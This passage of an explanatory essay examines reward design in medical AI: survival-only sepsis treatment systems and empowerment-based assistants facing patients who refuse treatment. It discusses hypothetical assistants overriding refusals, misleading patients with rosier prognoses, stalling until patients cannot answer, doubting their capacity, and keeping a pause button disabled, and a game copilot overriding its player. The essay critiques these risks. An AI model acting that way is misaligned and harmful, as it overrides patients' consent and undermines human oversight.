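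If sedation shortened the patient's life by a day, neither total would change, because each day of unconsciousness counts as zero. Suppose instead that a drug shortened life by a day but left the patient awake and comfortable, with the same choices as before. Empowerment would then be 6 bits over three days, lower than the 8 bits for four days of distress. If the comfortable state had a value of 0.3, the QALY calculation would give the drug the higher total, 0.9 quality-adjusted days compared with −2.27 for the four days of distress.

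### The patient's earlier choice

Both measures give continuous deep sedation the same score as a lethal injection at the start of the four days, although the difference matters greatly to many patients, relatives and doctors. Surges and colleagues ask care teams to give the family time to say goodbye before the patient falls asleep, but the scores don't include this either.

Both measures also omit whether the patient wanted to die this way. One patient may have written a year earlier that they wished to be asleep at the end, while another, in equal distress, may have asked to stay awake for a last prayer or to hear their children's voices. If doctors sedate both, the scores are identical, even though the doctors have respected the first patient's decision and overridden the second's. Such differences mattered to Rubin's hospital patients, most of whom would give up a year of life to avoid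 dying in intensive care. ICECAP-SCM comes closer because it includes having a say in decisions about life and care. But a deeply sedated patient cannot fill in the questionnaire, so someone has to ask beforehand and record the answer.

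## What do medical AI systems learn when survival is the only reward?

Researchers have trained AI systems on hospital records to recommend treatment in intensive care. Many of these systems count survival as success and death as failure, whatever the patient wanted.

Much of the work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when.

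### Learning from other doctors' decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The designer has to specify three things:

- **States** describe the patient at a given time, for example by blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results.
- **Actions** are the available choices, such as a dose of each drug.
- **The reward function** scores what happens.

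A rule that gives an action for every state is called a policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, using this relation:

value of an action = reward now + γ × average value of the next state

As in goal-attainment power, γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1. If the only reward comes at the end, the value of a dose today depends entirely on the final outcome it is likely to lead to.

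A system can learn a video game by losing thousands of times. Letting a medical system experiment on patients this way would be unethical, so it learns from records of what doctors did and what happened next. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) identifies this lack of exploration as the key difference from learning in a simulator. If doctors never tried a treatment on a certain kind of patient, the records contain no evidence about how well it works for those patients.

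### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described an influential early system, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it with records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units.

The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, and a clustering program used them to sort the steps into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions. The system could choose only actions that doctors had taken reasonably often in the same state.

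The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Ignoring the small discount, a patient with probability p of survival has a value of 100p − 100(1 − p), so a 90% chance is worth 80. A patient who has gone home and one who is in pain on a ventilator both earn +100 on day 90. As with surgical ratings based on 30-day mortality, a death the day after the cutoff does not count.

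The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the test units received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. The researchers estimated the median value of its policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Without the discount, these values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. If these estimates were right, the new policy would prevent almost two-thirds of deaths, a surprisingly large effect for an illness in which new treatments had repeatedly failed to reduce mortality.

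### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

No doctor had followed the AI Clinician's policy when treating patients, so the researchers had to estimate its results from past records. They used importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors made the choices the system would have made. Such patients are rare. If a doctor and the system agree 60% of the time, they agree at all 13 steps of a typical stay for only about one patient in 770.

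*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem using a similar sepsis system trained on the same Boston database. Three of its co-authors had also helped develop the AI Clinician. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate, and their stays were much shorter than usual. One version of the method ranked never giving either treatment above all other policies, because the only patients whose care matched that policy were well enough to need neither.

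The learned policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, looked better. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by excluding rare actions. They also adjusted the importance sampling so that no patient was completely excluded from the evaluation, but patients whose doctors had often disagreed with the system still had little weight.

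Their other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients who had received roughly the recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, so death rates tend to be high among patients who received much more than a low recommended dose.

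Jeter and colleagues (2019) re-examined the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of their runs, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this score reflected only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor, not less. That answers the charge that it had simply learned to withhold drugs, but the estimate of 84.5 may still be inaccurate, since a method that overrates one policy so badly could overrate another. Komorowski's group also objected that Jeter's group had used a different model and far fewer patients, and agreed that the AI Clinician was far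 from ready for clinical use.

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to account for short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival. They wrote that they had chosen 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". Survival is a better goal than a blood-pressure reading, but Fried and colleagues' survey of treatments that seriously ill people would refuse shows that it is not all that matters to patients.

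### Treatments to avoid

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, describe a system that identifies treatments doctors should avoid, which is a more modest task than finding the best treatment. It is meant to keep patients out of medical dead-ends, which are states from which a patient will die whatever anyone does.

The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The value Q of a treatment therefore lies between −1 and 0, and −Q is the lowest risk of death that is still achievable after giving it. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is safe, in their sense, if it follows this rule:

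chance of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 + Q

If a treatment leaves an 80% risk of death even with the best possible care afterwards, Q is −0.8, and the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. A second network estimates the chance of recovery, and the system raises a red flag only if both estimates are bad.

Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died, and kept a fifth of the records for testing. A day before the end of the record, the system flagged 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died and 0.6% of those given to survivors. The researchers did not test the system on another hospital's records or ask doctors to review the flagged treatments.

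An accurate warning could help patients who want comfort, because it might prompt a conversation about stopping treatment. Fatemi and colleagues mention that doctors in acute care tend to overtreat. But the reward does not account for comfort. In a dead-end, every treatment has a value of −1, so morphine for pain scores the same as another week on a ventilator. Outside a dead-end, any treatment with a 2% chance of survival scores higher than a peaceful course with a 1% chance.

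### When a chosen death counts as a failure

Some patients in these records died after they or their families decided to stop treatment. The AI Clinician's developers left out patients "with evidence of withdrawal of treatment" (Komorowski, *Life Sciences Reporting Summary*). Doctors treating these patients were no longer trying to prolong life, so their decisions would have misled a system built to maximise survival.

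The developers identified such patients indirectly, by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data and died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses a patient who never had vasopressors and whose family asked doctors to remove the ventilator. It also misses someone who left hospital to die at home three weeks later. Both deaths would count as −100. The developers also did not exclude patients for having a do-not-resuscitate order.

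Excluding these patients keeps the system from counting a decision to withdraw treatment as a medical error, but it also removes the examples of doctors stopping treatment for a good reason.

Fatemi and colleagues kept these deaths in. Their definition of death includes cases where staff disconnect life support or "a patient requests a cessation of treatment". None of the 44 patient variables records such a request or a do-not-resuscitate order. The paper prints nursing notes for three patients who died, and all three had do-not-resuscitate orders. Two had been moved, or were about to be moved, to comfort measures only, and the third patient's family was considering it. Each of these deaths scores −1, the same as the death of someone who wanted every possible treatment.

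An invented example shows how this can distort what a system learns. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data, but half have asked for comfort-focused care:

| Patients' wishes | Vasopressor | Survived | Died | Average reward (±100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (50 patients) | none | 5 | 45 | −80 |
| Longest possible life (50 patients) | high dose | 30 | 20 | +20 |

The high dose appears to be worth 100 points. The drug may account for some of that difference, but some may arise because doctors also withheld ventilators and dialysis from the first group. A system without information about the patients' wishes would recommend the high dose to all 100, including the 50 who did not want it, and would treat the doctors' decision to respect those wishes as a mistake.

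The error can also make patients look more hopeless than they are. Suppose doctors remove the ventilator from 80 of every 100 patients in a certain state, and five of the 20 who stay on it survive. The survival rate in the records is 5%, although it is 25% among those who stay on the ventilator. A system that controls only fluids and vasopressors could wrongly classify this state as close to a dead-end.

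### Adding organ function

Most designers who add to the survival reward use measurements of the body. One reason is that a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which of a dozen earlier doses helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gives +15 for surviving intensive care and −15 for dying there, with small adjustments along the way for organ failure and lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. It measures organ failure with the SOFA score, which rises from 0 to 24 as organ failure worsens.

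Recent systems still use this formula. *medDreamer* (2025) combines the same two measurements with a reward for survival. For patients on ventilators, it instead rewards keeping oxygen levels and blood pressure within an acceptable range, so the distress of being on a ventilator does not affect the score. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which applies the formula to a language model, also adds 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death. It subtracts 0.125 for each extra point of organ failure, so a rise from 0 to 24 would subtract 3 points, compared with the 30-point difference between survival and death. It also subtracts 10 points for breaking a treatment guideline, but none for pain.

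*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves further from survival as the only reward. Its sepsis reward follows the severity of organ failure and penalizes unnecessarily aggressive use of vasopressors. This reward could spare patients some treatment, but it still measures organ function and drug doses rather than how patients feel. Organ-failure scores can even count against comfort. One such score, SOFA, includes a test of consciousness, so a patient sedated to relieve suffering may score as if their brain were failing, unless staff record the result they would expect without the sedative.

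Changing the reward changes the recommended treatment. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained systems to recommend sepsis treatment, using records of 7,956 patients. One reward tracked, hour by hour, the predicted risk of death within 30 days, while others combined survival time with organ function at the end of the stay. The recommendations also changed with the length of the time steps, and even with the random numbers used to start the training. Two systems may therefore disagree about a dose because of chance rather than because their designers valued different things. Lu and colleagues add that there is no ground truth for deciding which version is right.

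### Starting vasopressin earlier

In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials have not established when to add it. In a large study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied the method to this narrower question by training a system to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and the dose of norepinephrine.

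The researchers developed the system with 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, while doctors gave it to 31%, and would have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the system's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower and the odds of needing a kidney machine were about half as high, but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

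The association with survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers either gave the reward's five parts equal weight or used two-hour steps.

Patients' wishes could explain part of the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could account for all of it if the factor was linked both to following the system's advice and to death by a little over 45% in each case. A decision to focus on comfort is a plausible candidate, because it makes doctors less likely to start another drug and makes death more likely. The study does not list do-not-resuscitate orders among its baseline characteristics. Since the system recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone, most patients who declined it and died would make its advice look better.

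There are other reasons for caution. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, about a separate observational study, concludes that outcomes depend more on the severity of the shock than on fixed time limits for starting the drug.

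Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their system prospectively, and they want randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to introduce it in real clinical settings. The 2025 study had no data on survivors' later thinking or physical abilities, and a trial that measured only deaths would not show how survivors fare either.

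### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to capture more of what happens to patients, including the burden of treatment. A language model read the discharge summary for each stay in intensive care and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course of the illness |
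|---|---|
| 5 | Survived and recovered well |
| 4 | Survived with significant remaining illness or disability |
| 3 | Survived with severe complications, perhaps close to death |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness, despite treatment |
| 1 | Died after a rapid or possibly preventable decline |

The researchers then trained a reward function to agree with these scores. For two patients whose total rewards are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the first had the better course is:

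probability = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two patients have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being ranked above the other, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards so that patients with higher scores usually rank higher. Pairs count for more if their scores are further apart and if their summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment.

Tan and colleagues kept the learning method the same and changed only the reward, which makes the comparison unusually clear. The policies trained on doctors' notes were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on standard outcomes, while mortality was similar. If this result holds up, a designer can take some of the burden of treatment into account without increasing mortality. But the evidence again comes from past records, so it needs a prospective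 test.

The scale still ranks every death below every survival, however poor the survivor's condition. A patient who survives in a near-terminal state scores 3, while one who dies peacefully after refusing further treatment can score no more than 2. The scale may also favour a long death over a short one, because someone who declines organ support and dies quickly seems to fit the description for a score of 1, while someone who dies after weeks of failed treatment fits that for 2. That order makes sense for detecting preventable deaths, but many patients would reverse it. The researchers call the rewards preference-based, but the preferences come from a language model's reading of doctors' notes, not from patients.

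### Using the patient's own values

A reward could instead use the value each patient places on the possible outcomes. Suppose treatment X saves more lives but leaves most survivors severely disabled, while treatment Y saves fewer people but most of them recover fully. Both patients in the table value full recovery at 100 and death at 0, but the first values life with severe disability at −20 and the second values it at 90.

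| | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 10% | 45% |
| Survival with severe disability | 55% | 10% |
| Death | 35% | 45% |
| **Survival reward (±100)** | **30** | **10** |
| **First patient's values** | **−1** | **43** |
| **Second patient's values** | **59.5** | **54** |

When survival is the reward, the system recommends X to both patients. If the reward were based on each patient's own values, it would recommend Y to the first and X to the second.

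Such a system would need information that intensive-care databases rarely contain. Researchers would have to follow survivors for months and ask how they were living, and doctors would have to ask patients, before they became too ill to answer, what they valued. Hospitals already record some wishes, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, and designers could include these in the description of each patient's state. The system would then compare patients with similar wishes, and the deaths of those who chose comfort would no longer make a high dose look better for everyone else. But if the reward for death stayed at −100, the system would still be trained to prevent the deaths of patients who had asked for comfort.

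## Would an empowerment assistant press treatment on a patient who refuses it?

Under most versions of the empowerment objective, a refusal that shortens life lowers the score. Proponents have discussed this mainly for suicide, so their arguments have to be adapted somewhat for a patient who declines a ventilator.

### A person who chooses to die

In the comments on Jacob Cannell's essay, a reader called JenniferRM imagined spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then deciding to die. Cannell answered that an AI devoted only to that person's empowerment "would not want you to ever give up". He added that by then the person might be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered. An AI that empowered humanity as a whole might also accept some suicides, because they would barely lower humanity's total empowerment.

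Neither qualification helps a patient in intensive care, who has little power and needs to be allowed to refuse treatment for some reason other than being a small part of a total. JenniferRM replied that the design has failed if people must overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they might validly want.

Cannell then argued that preventing suicide counts in favour of empowerment. He compared empowerment with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He said an AI that did this perfectly would also prevent suicide.

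Cannell's best argument concerns Bob, a happy man until a cosmic ray gives him a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even now he would probably accept a cure for his depression. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would rather live without their suffering. This is a good reason to treat a depressed person who may recover, but it depends on there being a cure, and doctors cannot end breathlessness for every patient with failing lungs.

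The argument also gives Bob's earlier wishes authority over his later ones. Many patients refuse ventilation in a document they wrote while well, so the same principle would support their refusal. Following it would have meant letting the father with ALS die when his eye movements failed, although by then he wanted intensive care.

Cannell's other arguments are weaker:

- **All possible Bobs.** Happy Bobs want to exist and suicidal Bobs do not, so an AI can satisfy both by making happy Bobs more common. That is a case for preventing the illness. Once a patient has it, doctors can choose only among the futures that remain.
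- **Caring about the distant future.** People who can foresee and control more of the future will give later years more weight, and so will value empowerment more. But they would also give more weight to pain in those years.
- **Other people's wishes.** Most people are not suicidal and prefer that others are not, and Cannell expects this preference to prevail when an AI combines everyone's. A majority can also favour refusal. Most of the older Americans whom Skolarus and colleagues surveyed would refuse life-prolonging treatment, and that is no reason to withhold it from the rest.

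Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell conceded that what people want and what empowers them do not converge for someone who wants to die. His case for empowering people without learning their values depends on that convergence.

### Refusing treatment is not suicide

The law distinguishes refusing treatment from assisted dying. In 1997 the US Supreme Court reasoned that a patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment dies of the disease, while a patient who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug. In 2002 England's High Court ruled that a hospital had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, on a ventilator after she asked doctors to switch it off. France's 2026 law on assisted dying makes the same distinction.

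Doctors treat a suicidal crisis as an emergency because it often passes and because the depression behind it may respond to treatment. When a patient refuses a ventilator, doctors check that the patient can understand the choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. If so, they must accept the refusal, even if they think it unwise. The patient may be refusing because of the tube, the sedation and the weeks in intensive care, and still hope to live without the ventilator.

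Cannell's point about Bob applies to some of these patients. Depression, delirium or a misunderstood prognosis can lead people to refuse treatment they would otherwise want, and someone newly paralysed may not know how well others have adapted. Those are reasons to treat the depression, explain the prognosis or suggest waiting. These reasons do not apply to a patient who understands the illness and has held the same view for years.

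An empowerment formula cannot draw this distinction. An overdose and a refused ventilator both end in zero bits if the patient dies.

### The copilot that would not land

A similar problem arises in an experiment by Du and colleagues with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They trained a copilot that could override the player's commands but could not see the flags. Its reward combined successful landings with a bonus for empowerment. Because true empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, the program instead tried ten random sequences of moves from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied.

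Twenty people landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's training included a small bonus, compared with 17% when it did not. The bonus made the spacecraft slower and steadier, but players lost some control of the sideways thrusters. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Landing was the goal of the game, but it lowered the bonus because a craft on the ground can go in fewer directions than one in the air.

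Other kinds of copilot can hover too. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people played with a copilot that often prevented any landing, and 13.8% of attempts ran out of time, which never happened when they flew alone. Letting the copilot step in only when its move was likely to be better than the player's across all the player's possible goals cut that figure to 0.1% and raised the success rate from 68.2% to 91.7%. Under a strict version of this rule, a medical assistant could correct a mistyped dose that served no goal, but it could not impose a ventilator, because that would be worse for a patient who wanted to die at home.

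When another commenter brought up the hovering copilot, Cannell replied that some weights had worked, so the failure was a matter of tuning. He also thought the game was too short to be a fair test. If the pilot had limited fuel and years of life after the mission, landing safely would leave more options than hovering, and an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land.

That is right about the spacecraft, because landing opens up new options later. Death does not, so looking further ahead makes matters worse for the patient in the running case. An assistant that looks one year ahead prefers course B, but one that looks five years ahead prefers course A.

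A recognised risk is that an empowerment assistant could obstruct goals that reduce a person's options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and warns that assistants should not stop people from having children. The paper's guarantee about average reward also assumes that people can eventually reach any state of the world. This fits poorly with death, since a dead person cannot reach any other state.

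### Asking twice, then obeying

Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation, particularly before doing something irreversible, but would eventually obey. If it never obeyed, the person could not achieve the goal behind the order.

In their example, a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits in advance to act once the person has given the same answer k times in a row. If the answers differ, the person starts again. Each answer takes one step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching the goal by γ. The person's capability to attain the goal is:

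C = γ^k × (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k × (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)]

The numerator is the discounted chance of answering correctly every time. In the denominator, the expression in round brackets after γ^k is the chance of having to start again. The table uses their error rate of 10% and their γ of 0.99.

| Times the person must say it | Chance that the assistant ends up doing the wrong thing | Capability |
|---|---|---|
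| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.941 |

With a 10% error rate, and if each step of delay reduces the goal's value by 1%, it is best to require the original order and one confirmation. The original order alone would be enough if the error rate were 1%. It would also be enough at the 10% error rate if each step of delay reduced the goal's value by 10%, as it might for a patient in agony.

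Few patients would object to confirming a refusal once, and a careful doctor would ask them to. But the calculation assumes that the assistant gives no weight to the person's later power. In it, both orders end the game, so neither leaves the person with more of a future. Refusing a ventilator is different, because accepting it may give the patient years of further choices. Heitzig and Potham point out that delaying an irreversible act lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. An assistant that values later power therefore has a reason to keep asking.

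### Who would get the right to refuse?

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would withhold the means of self-harm from anyone likely to use them, and the same reasoning can apply to the right to stop treatment. Suppose a patient on a ventilator can attain seven goals in each of the next five years, and being able to have the machine switched off would add an eighth. If the patient uses this option, death follows at the end of the first year. With a dead patient counted as zero bits, all exponents at 1 and no discounting, the assistant tries to keep these sums small:

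- Option withheld: 5 × 1/7 = 0.71
- Option offered but not used: 5 × 1/8 = 0.63
- Option offered and used: 1/8 + 4 × 1 = 4.13

Offering the option to stop treatment gives the smaller sum on average only if the patient has less than about a 2.6% chance of using it. With a plain sum of bits, the limit is about 8%. Such an assistant would therefore offer the option mainly to patients who do not want it.

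Binding promises might improve the result. Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would make them, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. A patient who fears being trapped on a ventilator may agree to try one for a week if doctors promise to stop on request, and may then recover. However, the assistant would promise whatever action scores best on its own measure, which in the example above is to keep the ventilator running.

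An assistant that can only talk could still press treatment on a patient. Heitzig and Potham warn that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if the truth would make those people's goals harder to attain. A medical assistant with a similar incentive could make a prognosis sound better than it is. It could also present treatment as the usual choice, which may be enough to persuade patients who tend to accept the default. When Heitzig and Potham first predicted the confirmation behaviour in 2025, they called for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

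### Assistants that exist today

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant completes only predictable text, and they tested it only on competitive programming problems. Its training covers only the next step, so the assistant gives no weight to a long life. In a clinic, an assistant trained this way might fill in the patient's address but leave the question about ventilation blank.

Leaving the choice to the patient would be good behaviour, but it depends on the decision being hard to predict. In simulated tests, the assistant learned to complete a user's text when a language model gave the completion at least about an 80% chance. If nine patients in ten accept a ventilator, an assistant trained on their forms could learn to fill in acceptance for the tenth, who does not. Ellis and colleagues also suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically.

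An assistant might also work for someone other than the patient. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to empower one user in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that was not trying to help the user. More capable assistants were not always more harmful. If a hospital or a frightened family is the user, the patient is the bystander, and the assistant's score would not include the patient's loss of influence.

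### Three patients and five objectives

The QALY does not protect refusal either. For example, suppose three patients would each live two years on a ventilator and die within days without it. The first refuses it and the second wants every possible week, but they have the same symptoms and can each reach four distinguishable futures a year. The third has locked-in syndrome, is content and wants to continue, and can make one yes-or-no decision a year that carers will act on.

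The public values the first two patients' state at 0.2 and the third's at −0.2. The patients themselves value their states at −0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. All these figures are invented. Each cell gives the score with the ventilator, then the score without it. Bold marks a choice that goes against the patient's wishes.

| Objective | Refuses ventilation | Wants every week | Locked in and content |
|---|---|---|---|
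| Channel capacity, in bit-years | **4 or 0: ventilate** | 4 or 0: ventilate | 2 or 0: ventilate |
| Goal-attainment power | **1 or −1: ventilate** | 1 or −1: ventilate | 0 or −1: ventilate |
| QALYs with public values | **0.4 or 0: ventilate** | 0.4 or 0: ventilate | **−0.4 or 0: stop** |
| QALYs with the patient's values | −0.6 or 0: stop | 1.8 or 0: ventilate | 1.6 or 0: ventilate |
| Survival alone, in years | **2 or 0: ventilate** | 2 or 0: ventilate | 2 or 0: ventilate |

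Four of the five objectives do not distinguish between the first two patients, because the patients differ only in what they want. The second row uses Heitzig and Potham's long-term total, with all exponents set to 1 and each year after death counted as zero bits. If the sum ended at death instead, an assistant with this objective would stop all three ventilators.

The patients' own values for health states give the right answer in all three cases, but only because the invented values fit their wishes. Some patients refuse treatment for reasons unrelated to health. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion after an accident may have forty healthy years ahead if transfused. The transfusion would then gain 40 QALYs even on the patient's own values for health states, because the calculation leaves out the religious belief behind the refusal.

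### Consent as a limit

When a competent patient refuses a treatment, doctors rule it out and recommend the best remaining option, rather than looking for a better way to score treatments. An assistant could do the same by choosing the highest-scoring option among those the patient accepts.

Subtracting points for overriding the patient would not have the same effect. If ignoring a refusal carried a 10-bit penalty, an assistant would still ignore it to gain 12 bits from four more years of life at 3 bits a year. A limit based on power could be worse. Heitzig and Potham mention a system that pursues some other aim but is not allowed to let long-term human power fall below its starting level. For a single patient, that rule could forbid the assistant from helping with any refusal that shortens life.

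The consent rule has to cover stopping treatment as well as starting it. Otherwise, an assistant that used public values could switch off the contented patient's ventilator. The rule doesn't entitle patients to every treatment they ask for, so it protects the patient who wants every possible week of life less than the one who refuses treatment.

### Possible repairs

Cannell accepts that an AI that pursues only empowerment would always save and never spend, and proposes that it learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment for the long term. This could work for someone with days to live, since the learned values would decide everything, but it works less well in the running case. If the short term is one year, the remaining years still give course A 8 bits and course B 3, so the patient's comfort in the first year would have to outweigh a difference of 5 bits. Extending the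 short term would help this patient, but empowerment would then contribute little.

Heitzig and Potham's compromise could help more. It has the assistant give more weight to some goals as it learns about the person. If the assistant became 90% sure that the patient wanted to die at home without a ventilator, that goal would dominate the score. The goal would also still count as achieved after death, so the assistant would no longer score the dead patient as powerless.

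The assistant treats what the patient says as evidence of what the patient wants. Suppose it starts by assuming that 5% of patients would refuse ventilation and that one answer in ten is a mistake. After one clear refusal, it should put the chance that the patient means it at only 32%. A second independent refusal raises this to 81%, and a third to 97%. A patient with a more unusual wish would have to repeat it more often to be believed. This conflicts with the rules of consent, under which a doctor may check that the patient has understood, but the decision then stands, however few other patients would make it.

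If patients had a veto, the assistant could give information and advice, but it could not start or continue a treatment if a patient able to decide refused it. JenniferRM similarly proposed an AI that offers help but acts only with the person's permission.

If the assistant still pursued empowerment within that limit, it would have an incentive to keep the veto from taking effect. It might delay asking about treatment until the patient was too ill to answer, or find reasons to doubt the patient's capacity to decide. A pause button might not prevent this. Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would usually leave one enabled, but not if it expected people to use it too often or to lose too much power while it was paused. The veto therefore requires a clinician's judgment of the patient's capacity and an early record of the patient's wishes, and the assistant must be unable to alter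 either.
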